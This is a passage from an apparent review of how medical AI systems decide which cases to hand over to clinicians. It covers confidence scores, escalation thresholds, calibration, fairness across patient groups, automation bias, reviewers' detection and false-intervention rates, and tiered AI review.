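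One score was the probability that the underlying language model gave to its diagnosis. The other was an agreement score. The team ran every case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. At an agreement threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and was right on 98.9% of them. At a threshold of 0.98 on the model's own probability, it kept 22.5% of cases and was right on 97.6% of them.

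Each method let about three errors through, but the agreement score sent 279 cases to clinicians and the probability score sent about 427. Three errors are too few to show that the agreement score's 98.9% accuracy is really better than the probability score's 97.6%, since three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 3.2%. The difference in the number of cases sent to clinicians is much harder to attribute to chance.

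A common measure of how well a score ranks answers is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. Agreement gave 0.86, and the model's probability gave 0.75.

Checking for agreement across five runs takes about five times as much computing as a single run. More runs also make the test stricter. The agent kept 51.7% of cases and made seven errors with three runs, compared with 46.3% and one error with ten.

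### Epilepsy prescriptions in Uganda

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar score for a different task, predicting which seizure medicines a child's doctor would prescribe. The study used clinic notes from two groups of children in Uganda, 332 in cohort A and 367 in cohort B. The system learned from 50 patients in cohort A by comparing its predictions with the real prescriptions and repeatedly rewriting its own instructions, which produced a series of versions. For a new visit, the five best versions each propose three drug combinations in order of preference. The confidence score is the weighted vote for the winning combination.

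| Cases the AI keeps | Cohort A: share kept | Cohort A: matches the doctor | Cohort B: share kept | Cohort B: matches the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 or more | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |
| Most confident quarter | 25% | 96% | 25% | 99% |
| Confidence of 0.90 or more | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence of 0.85 or more | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
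| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

In cohort B, the system disagrees with the doctor on 25 of every 100 visits if it escalates none of them. If it escalates the half it is least confident about, the number falls to about two or three, a 90% reduction.

However, a disagreement is not always an error. The doctors' choices reflected what the pharmacy had in stock and what families could afford, and the system may have learned those limits along with good practice. The half of visits on which the system is confident is also probably the easier half, because children on one drug are much easier to predict than children on several. A disproportionate share of the visits sent to a specialist are therefore likely to involve children with complicated treatment.

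### Triage of messages from Medicaid patients

The ranking was much weaker in a study of text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. Three physicians read each message without seeing the AI's output and found 165 (8.2%) that described a hazard such as an overdose or a cardiac symptom. The team then tested 13 tools and many combinations of them.

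The best setting caught 85.5% of the hazards. For every 1,000 messages, it sent 729 to clinicians and missed 12 hazards. Choosing 729 messages at random would catch about 73% of the hazards, so the software added only about 12 percentage points. A hazardous message had a 59% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. Even these results may overstate the software's performance, because the team used the same messages to choose this setting from more than 2,000 that caught at least 85% of the hazards.

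An alternative rule escalated any message that at least two of the 13 tools flagged. It caught 93.9% of hazards but escalated 88% of messages. Of the 244 messages it did not escalate, 10 (4.1%) were hazardous, so even the messages with the fewest flags were still hazardous half as often as messages overall.

Basu and colleagues conclude that no tool was accurate enough to work without clinicians, but that a sensitive screen followed by clinician review is workable. However, a screen that passes on nearly three-quarters of messages saves clinicians little reading, and patients whose hazards it misses may wait longer than if a person had read every message.

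### How ranking sets the slope

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. The software escalates a note if its confidence is low, if the symptoms in the note do not support the category, or if the language of the note seems likely to cause problems. On 5,000 notes, its accuracy was 71.5% overall and 84.4% on the 72.3% of notes it did not escalate. By these figures, it misclassified about 62% of the notes it escalated.

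The studies differ in what counts as an error, but for each of them it is possible to work out what share of the AI's errors ended up with a clinician:

| System | Share of cases escalated | Share of AI errors escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, agreement between runs | 51% | 94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, model's own probability | 78% | 94% |
| Rajesh and colleagues, cohort A | 50% | 83% |
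| Rajesh and colleagues, cohort B | 50% | 90% |
| Ali and colleagues | 28% | 60% |
| Basu and colleagues, 85.5% sensitivity | 73% | 86% |

(For Basu and colleagues, an error is a hazard that the software would miss if it cleared every message.)

If cases were escalated at random, the share of errors escalated would match the share of cases escalated in the two columns. The message screen and the agent that compared repeated runs both caught most of their errors, but the agent's curve drops steeply, while the screen's is close to the straight line of random escalation. A hospital needs to compare the two shares to see this difference, because sensitivity alone does not show it.

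The curve can only get so steep. With a perfect score, a system would escalate every wrong answer before any right one, so the agent in the hospital-records test would need to hand over only 52 cases, or 9%, to have no errors left. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real system and this ideal into five parts: cases that are ambiguous whatever the method, cases beyond the model's ability, cases the score ranks in the wrong order, chance variation in small samples, and the effects of imperfect implementation or a change in the data. A better score alone reduces only the ranking errors. A hospital may do better to buy a more capable model, or its cases may be so ambiguous that neither a better score nor a better model helps much.

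### Letting the model choose for itself

A simpler approach skips the score and instructs the model to hand over any case it is unsure about. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested the language model Qwen on 50 synthetic patients, showing it each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, for 200 situations in all. In one run, Qwen could either diagnose the patient or abstain. In a separate run on the same cases, it could diagnose, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. After asking, it had to diagnose or defer.

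| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses made (coverage) | 137 (68.5%) | 108 (54.0%) |
| Right | 105 (52.5%) | 78 (39.0%) |
| Wrong | 32 (16.0%) | 30 (15.0%) |
| Error rate among diagnoses made | 23% | 28% |

With three choices, Qwen made 27 fewer right diagnoses and two fewer wrong ones. If it had dropped 29 diagnoses at random, about seven would have been wrong. With so few patients, the gap between two and seven could easily be due to chance, and so could the drop in wrong diagnoses, but the drop in right diagnoses is statistically clear.

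The totals also don't show how results differed between patients with full and partial evidence. When Qwen had all the evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two. But in half of the full-evidence situations, it asked for more information when there was none left to give, and so reached no decision. When it had only part of the evidence, where the option to ask should have helped most, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28.

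Models also escalate at very different rates when left to decide. Given the same three options, Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed immediately in 65% of situations, GPT-5.6 Terra in 53.5% and Qwen in 18.5%. A hospital that switched models without changing its instructions could therefore unintentionally change its escalation rate severalfold.

Some models hardly ever abstain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to 3,800 clinical questions, with the option to abstain. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations. Marking an answer differs from diagnosing a patient, but a clinic that escalated cases only when those models abstained would escalate very few.

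A model that only answers or abstains also gives the clinic no threshold to adjust, so its balance between coverage and accuracy is fixed. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the language model only to talk to the patient. A separate program keeps a running probability for each disease, chooses the next question, and makes a diagnosis once one disease's probability passes a threshold. If none does within a fixed number of questions, the program abstains. A clinic can lower the threshold to increase coverage or raise it to increase accuracy. In one test with 100 simulated patients, the system diagnosed 82 correctly, which was 85% of those it diagnosed, so it diagnosed about 96.

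### Confident errors

A threshold cannot catch an error that the system makes with full confidence. Zhang and colleagues found several such errors in a second test on published case reports. In one case, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. It fixed on a familiar explanation and gave too little weight to the evidence that would have ruled it out. Repeating the run does not help, because the agent makes the same mistake each time.

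Some of the apparent errors were faults in the answer key. In one case from the hospital records, the agent agreed with the radiologist that the patient had epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel. The billing codes had no entry for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis and the agent's answer was marked wrong. A hospital that checks a sample of its AI's confident decisions will need clinicians to review the cases where the AI and the record disagree, or it will count errors in the records against the software.

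Missing information is a more general danger. When the same team withheld each patient's initial history and let the simulated patient give unreliable answers, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement between runs also fell sharply, so a hospital that used agreement as its score would have sent more cases to clinicians. The model's own probability changed much less, and for pneumonia it rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy dropped. A hospital that used this probability as its score would have left many of those pneumonia cases to the model.

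Extra information can also make a system more confident without making it more accurate. Yang and Wu compared questions that Qwen chose with questions picked at random. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own questions and 57% of the time after random ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The diagnoses were about equally accurate, with 65% correct after its own questions and 67% after random ones.

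The system of Kesmen and colleagues has a different weakness. It can diagnose only the diseases on its list, and their probabilities always add up to 100%. If a patient has an unlisted disease, it may be that no diagnosis passes the threshold, and then the system rightly abstains. But if the symptoms closely resemble those of a listed disease, the system can make a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

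### Poor calibration and new populations

A badly calibrated score can still rank cases well, and fixing the calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that recalibrating scores without changing the order of cases cannot bring a system closer to the perfect ranking. But calibration matters if a clinic chooses its threshold by reading the scores as probabilities.

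For example, in cohort A of the epilepsy results, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 raises coverage from 33% to 56% and reduces the average match with the doctor from 94% to 86%. The visits added by the lower threshold, which have a stated confidence between 85% and 90%, have an estimated match of only about 75%, based on these figures. In cohort B, the match for the same band is about 82%.

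More accurate software can be worse calibrated. Ali and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a test with equal numbers of each kind of case. Their own model had the highest accuracy, 82%, but its gap was 11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for a standard model with 77% accuracy. Their model's gap ranged from 8 points in Punjabi to 16 in English, so a single confidence threshold would be stricter in some languages than in others.

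Changes in the patient population can worsen the ranking as well as the calibration. On the published case reports, which were harder and spanned ten groups of specialties, the ranking measure for the agent's agreement score fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Its best accuracy was 89.9%, with 32% of cases kept. A hospital that expected 98.9% accuracy on half its cases would have seen many more errors than it expected.

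The fall was much larger for the Medicaid messages. Basu and colleagues also tested their tools on 41 messages that physicians had written. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 82% of the hazards in those messages but 30% in the real ones, and GPT-5.5 caught 85% and 32%. Real patients wrote more simply and used far more slang. When the team showed each model eight similar messages with the correct labels, both caught every hazard in the physicians' messages, but their rates on the real ones fell to 22% and 26%. The companies that make them have since released stronger models, which may do better. Even so, a hospital could not have learned from the physicians' messages how well these models would do on its own patients' messages.

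A system can do better in a new population than in the one it learned from. The epilepsy system learned only from cohort A but did better in cohort B at every threshold, even though the cohorts had different clinicians and styles of record. Both cohorts came from specialist referral centres in Uganda, which may explain why performance did not drop.

A threshold that suits one version of a system can be wrong for another, even when the patients stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tried three programs for judging whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent kept 74% of cases with one program and about 63% with the others, with no gain in accuracy. A clinic has to set its threshold again whenever this program changes, including after a software update.

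### Groups that benefit less from escalation

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) shows that selective classification can widen the gap in accuracy between groups even while average accuracy improves, so the method can appear to work well if nobody looks at each group separately. A misleading shortcut in the training data often causes the wider gap, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023).

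Suppose, for example, that software for spotting collapsed lungs has learned to look for the chest tube that doctors use to treat them. It will often miss the patients who have no tube yet, and it will be confident about it. These invented numbers show what happens when a threshold escalates the less confident half of each group:

| | 100 patients with no tube yet | 900 other patients | All 1,000 |
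|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI keeps everyone | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy among the half it keeps | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| Unreviewed errors if the AI keeps everyone | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Unreviewed errors among the half it keeps | 40 | 10 | 50 |

In the small group, most of the low-confidence answers sent to a clinician are right, and most of the wrong answers stay with the AI. Accuracy in that group therefore halves, while overall accuracy improves.

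Unreviewed errors fall in both groups, by a third among the untreated patients and by almost nine-tenths among everyone else, so accuracy among kept cases makes the effect on patients look worse than it is. But the untreated patients get much less protection from the same number of reviews per person, and they need it more.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups that are rare in the training data. Patients in these groups are then sent to a clinician more often, while everyone else gets a decision made with the AI's help. They may get better care if the clinician is better than the AI, but if the queue is long, they bear most of the harm from waiting.

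Age may matter in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent was less accurate for older patients than for younger adults, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this gap could affect which cases the agent keeps. They could not tell whether the cause was harder cases, poorer records or bias in the model.

Jones and colleagues found that selective classification works better when a model is equally accurate in every group before it escalates anything. They therefore suggest training methods that concentrate on the group with the worst results. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes instead that the system abstain only when the data rule out every consistent answer for a subgroup. If a subgroup is merely small, the system relies on the larger groups to which its members belong. This stops the system from escalating cases just because it has seen few similar people,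 but it could go wrong if the small subgroup differs from the larger ones.

A clinic can check its own system without settling this debate. If it has enough labelled cases, it can draw a separate curve for each group. Basu and colleagues had 165 hazards in 2,000 messages, which left too few in some subgroups to say much about those subgroups.

### Accuracy and harm

All of these curves count errors, and most give every error the same weight, which can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 91.4% of the Medicaid messages correctly because most were harmless and it called nearly all of them harmless, but it missed 162 of the 165 hazards. A simple statistical model, at its default setting, flagged almost everything, so it was right only 16.5% of the time but missed five hazards.

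One of the tools that Basu and colleagues tested was trained with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. At that ratio, Gemini's errors add up to 4,060 units of harm, and the simple model's add up to 1,790. If clinicians read all 2,000 messages and caught every hazard, the total would be 1,835, so the simple model is only slightly better than not sorting the messages.

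Severity should also affect the order of escalation. A system that sorts only by confidence would escalate a 20% chance of a wasted appointment before a 2% chance of a fatal error. To avoid this, it has to estimate how bad each error would be, or at least escalate dangerous conditions at a lower probability of error.

Errors in a benchmark can also be less harmful than they look. In one of the published case reports, the agent diagnosed a severe heart attack in a patient who turned out to have Takotsubo syndrome, a stress-related condition that closely resembles a heart attack. This counted as a confident error. But a heart attack was the sensible thing to suspect when the patient arrived, and the physicians who reviewed such cases judged that the agent's answers fitted the symptoms at that stage better than the answer key did.

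## How many AI errors a clinician catches

Sending a doubtful case to a clinician prevents harm only if the clinician corrects the AI's error. The worked example with 10,000 decisions used invented figures, with reviewers catching 80% of the errors and introducing 5 new ones per 1,000 cases. In experiments, clinicians have mostly caught less than 80% of errors, and in one experiment they also introduced new errors far more often.

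Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch (the detection rate). Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overturn a decision that the AI got right. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, calls this false intervention. A reviewer who rejected everything would stop every error but would be useless, because they would also overturn every correct decision.

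### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

Ordinary records aren't enough to calculate either rate, because nobody has marked which of the AI's decisions were wrong. A prescription pilot in Utah reports how often clinicians agree with the AI, but when the AI is rarely wrong, that figure is nearly the same for careful and careless reviewers. If the AI is wrong on 2% of decisions, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time.

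The usual way to measure how many AI errors a reviewer catches is to insert errors on purpose. Suppose a clinic gives a reviewer 200 AI decisions, 40 with inserted errors and 160 known to be correct. If the reviewer corrects 28 of the errors and overturns 4 of the correct decisions, the detection rate is 70% and the false intervention rate is 2.5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 53% to 83% for detection and from 0.7% to 6.3% for false intervention.

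This reviewer may do more harm than good. If the real AI is wrong on 2% of decisions, then in 10,000 decisions the reviewer corrects 140 of the 200 errors but makes 245 of the 9,800 correct answers wrong. Correct answers are so much more common than errors that even a small false intervention rate can outweigh a good detection rate.

Srivastava would credit human oversight only if it passes a test of this kind at a realistic workload, with the worse end of each confidence interval meeting a standard set beforehand. The test should also record how long reviewers take, because very short typical times and near-total approval together suggest rubber-stamping. Srivastava concedes that such tests are expensive and that people can game them, and nobody has yet shown that the method as a whole improves decisions.

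A reviewer may reject a wrong answer and replace it with a different wrong answer, so the clinic has to score the final decision, not just the objection. If the test inserts errors into live cases, someone has to intercept any that the reviewer misses before they reach the patient. In the main experiments on wrong AI advice, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong. Reviewers who see one error in 50 cases may well be less alert, even without fatigue or a heavy workload, so the experiments could overstate how many errors clinicians catch at work.

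### Experiments with wrong AI advice

The clearest numbers come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. Beside each mammogram was a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

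| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the last 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. By this estimate, the very experienced radiologists scored barely higher than the fake AI. The other two groups scored lower than it did, because they accepted most of its wrong grades and rejected about a fifth of its right ones.

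Those rates are much worse than the worked example assumed. In that example, full review causes more harm than the AI alone when the detection rate is 20%. However, a wrong mammogram grade is often close to the correct one, so the 80% of errors that the radiologists didn't catch were not all missed cancers.

Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group saw unaltered recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six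 cases.

Reviewers scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

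The effect on the altered cases must have been larger, since half of the cases in the flawed group were the same as in the other group. If both groups did equally well on those shared cases, physicians in the flawed group named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. This is not quite a detection rate, because about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never saw the error.

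The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats the gap between the two groups as the measure of automation bias, which seems too strong. The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that advice gave them. The trial has no third group working without AI, so it cannot separate physicians who were misled by the advice from those who would have got the case wrong anyway.

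An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals did have such a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

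Inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the results of less-experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output removed much of that gain. A hospital that has junior doctors approve AI decisions may therefore see their average accuracy rise while getting a weak check on the AI's mistakes.

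### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

Few studies have all three arms needed to show whether clinicians at full escalation do better with or without the AI's answer, and how either compares with the AI alone.

In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*), fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without the model, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model therefore got at most about an eighth of the possible benefit, or 2 of those 16 points.

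That result came from GPT-4 and physicians who had little practice with such tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of AI suggestions during a live simulated consultation, notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement when physicians received information in stages. It also cites signs of larger benefits when physicians have training in AI or when the model is built into a collaborative workflow. Training may improve average performance, but the Pakistani result shows that it does not remove the problem of wrong advice.

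Diagnostic AI has since advanced much further. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file reveals a finding only if the physician or AI asks for it. When the physician or AI commits to a diagnosis, a second model compares it with the published one. The diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

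IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the 2026 figures, which sit beside the earlier trial like this:

| Test | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, six written cases | 16 points above clinicians alone | 74% | 76% |
| Microsoft, 304 very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | no result reported |
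| Microsoft, 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | no result reported |

The physicians in Microsoft's study could consult reference materials but worked individually, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. In a hospital, cases as hard as the study's 304 would usually go to specialists or a team, neither of which the study included. Most of the AI's advantage came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short instruction and none of Microsoft's coordinating software got 78.9% of the very hard cases right.

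The emergency cases are more typical, and the gap there is still 33 points. However, Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that they came from patients who were admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis on record, so they don't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. When clinicians rechecked 71 of the cases, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If nearly a fifth of the other reference diagnoses are also doubtful, both the AI's and the physicians' scores are inexact, but that alone would not explain a gap of 33 points.

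The published comparison is between MAI-DxO alone and physicians alone, and neither UA.News nor Libnanews reports an arm in which physicians worked with the system. The comparison therefore does not show how many of the system's errors physicians would catch, or what would happen if a physician had to approve each diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care. As described, that study will also compare the AI's assessments with those of doctors working independently.

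### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

A less accurate reviewer can still improve on the AI. If all errors are equally bad and waiting does no harm, review reduces errors whenever:

detection rate × AI error rate > false intervention rate × (1 − AI error rate)

On Microsoft's very hard cases, the AI made about 168 errors per 1,000 cases. A physician who caught half of them would prevent 84 errors, but review would increase the total number of errors if the physician also changed more than 84 of the 832 correct diagnoses (about 10%) to wrong ones. This limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. At an AI error rate of 2%, the limit for a physician with the same detection rate would be only about 1% of correct diagnoses.

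The number of errors left after review then depends heavily on how physicians handle disagreements with the AI. Suppose that, on the very hard cases, physicians were equally likely to be right whether or not the AI was. If they always entered their own diagnosis, they would correct 61 of the AI's 168 errors but spoil 532 of its correct answers, for 639 errors in total. If they always accepted the AI's answer, all 168 errors would remain. If they overrode the AI only when it was wrong and they were right, 107 would remain. Real physicians would fall somewhere in this range, but we cannot determine where from the study.

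A hospital with software this accurate could therefore cause more harm by escalating every case than by escalating none. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the same result for people checking facts with the newer model.

This may not apply directly to a ward. A physician at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey and sweaty, which may not be in the record. A physician who mostly catches fatal errors could also reduce harm while lowering accuracy. And a clinic can choose to escalate only the cases where its reviewers do better than the AI.

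### Adding a second and third reviewer

If one reviewer misses too many errors, a hospital could add another. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors that reach them. On average, 20 errors would remain after the first reviewer, 4 after the second and 0.8 after the third.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that reviewers miss errors independently. Some errors fool nearly everyone, for example when a rare disease looks exactly like a common one or when the record is wrong. Suppose reviewers catch none of 10 such errors and each catches eight-ninths of the other 90. The first reviewer still catches 80 of the 100, so testing reviewers one at a time would not distinguish this case from one where their misses are independent.

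| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 10 errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

In the second column of results, the third reviewer costs as much as the first and catches one error. Adding more reviewers would never bring the total below 10.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 20%, they miss the same errors, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. Srivastava suggests assuming this worst case unless someone has tested the reviewers together.

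Extra reviewers also introduce errors. In the worked example, full review by one person cuts 200 errors to 90, of which 50 are new. Suppose a second person reviews every case at the same rates and catches 80% of those 90, whether the AI or the first reviewer made them. The second reviewer misses 18 errors and adds 50, for a total of 68. A third reviewer brings the total to about 64, so the hospital would pay for 10,000 more reviews to prevent about four errors, even if the reviewers were perfectly independent. No number of additional reviewers can bring the total below 62.5.

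Hospitals have long experience with a second checker, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In a 2020 review in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to say that double-checking prevents more medication errors than single checking. In a 2021 study in the same journal, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. The nurses did nearly all of the required double checks, but only about 1% were independent, because the first nurse usually told the second what to expect.

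Required double checks had no clear link with fewer errors in that study, but so few of those doses went without a second check that the comparison is not very informative. Errors were less common when nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, perhaps because those nurses had a reason to look. A clinician who sees the AI's answer, or a colleague's approval of it, before looking at the case is in much the same position as the second nurse. The double reading of mammograms in Europe may work better if the second radiologist does not know what the first one decided.

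### AI reviewers in layers

Software can also do the reviewing, at much lower cost. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system in which language models fill three tiers of clinical roles, roughly nurse, physician and specialist. One model picks the roles a case needs, and another assigns them to tiers. Each reviewer gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any reviewer in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case moves to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. A final model combines all the opinions into a decision.

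Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of healthcare safety questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the results on medical triage were:

| Method | Triage accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model | 53.2% |
| One model, shown worked examples | 55.2% |
| Majority vote of several models | 54.1% |
| Debate between several models | 55.5% |
| Best other methods | 57.1% |
| Tiered Agentic Oversight | 62.0% |

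The tiered system also gets worked examples, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. The tiered system's error rate is 38.0%, compared with 44.8% in that row, so all the layers together removed about 15% of the errors. Three independent reviewers who each caught 80% would have removed more than 99%.

Voting helped even less. It beat a single model by about one point on triage and did worse on SafetyBench, another of the five tests (85.2% against 90.8% for the single model). We would expect this if copies of a model make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, though they learn from much of the same text.

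Removing the first tier hurt performance the most, and putting stronger models in the early tiers improved it by more than 2% over worse arrangements. If a hospital uses a cheap model for the first look and saves its best model for hard cases, the best model can only help with cases that the first tier passes on.

The system often requested human review even when its confidence was above 0.90, mostly because it had rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible, since severity as well as doubt can justify escalation. In a small additional study, clinician feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, so human reviewers caught errors that the three AI tiers had missed.

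### Why a clinician in the loop may not be a failsafe

Regulators have largely relied on clinicians to catch AI errors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*, that this reliance is a mistake. They argue that it lets developers release products sooner and moves responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor.

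In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. To overrule it, the doctor has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient. If the doctor overrules it and the AI was right, the patient's treatment is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

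So a doctor can be fairly sure that the AI is wrong and still have good personal reasons to accept its answer. Unlike automation bias, this problem would remain even if doctors checked more carefully. It also suggests that the detection rate depends on whether the AI has missed a disease or raised a false alarm. A doctor risks little by correcting a missed disease but takes a personal risk by dismissing a false alarm. Doctors who sign off on the AI's answers might then catch many missed diseases but let most unnecessary treatment through.

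Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that the arrangement assumes clinicians can care for patients and reliably find errors in complex software at the same time, when many are already at the limit of their time and attention. The experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice mostly support this criticism. No group came close to catching every error, and neither training nor long experience solved the problem.

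An unreliable check can still be worth having. In the worked example, reviewers who catch only 40% of errors reduce the total from 200 to 150 if the clinic sends them the right cases. But the evidence shows that a clinician's signature does not guarantee that an AI decision is safe. A developer who reports that a doctor approves every output still has to show how many errors the doctor stops.

### Redesigning the review

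The main reply to *The BMJ*'s critics is that most reviews of AI output are badly designed, and that clinicians could catch more errors with a better design. The simplest change is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AI then cannot influence their first judgement, and every disagreement is visible.

Suppose an AI makes a yes-or-no decision on 10,000 cases and is wrong on 200, and a clinician who has not seen its answers is wrong on 5% of the same cases, independently of the AI. They disagree on 680 cases, of which the clinician is right on 190 and the AI on 490. On 10 more cases both are wrong, so they agree and nobody notices the error. Disagreement therefore exposes 190 of the AI's 200 errors, or 95%, far more than the radiologists or the Pakistani physicians caught.

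But the clinician still has to handle the disagreements well. Clinicians who always kept their first answer would make 500 errors, more than the AI alone. If a third person decided the 680 disputed cases and got 90% of them right, 78 errors would remain in total. The best result in the worked example was about the same, at 77 errors, but took half as many reviews. Judging first makes more sense for cases the AI has already escalated than for all cases. It also takes longer than glancing at an answer, and it helps less if clinicians and the AI find the same cases hard.

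Another option is to warn clinicians when the AI's answer looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with a percentage rating for each recommendation. The percentage was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

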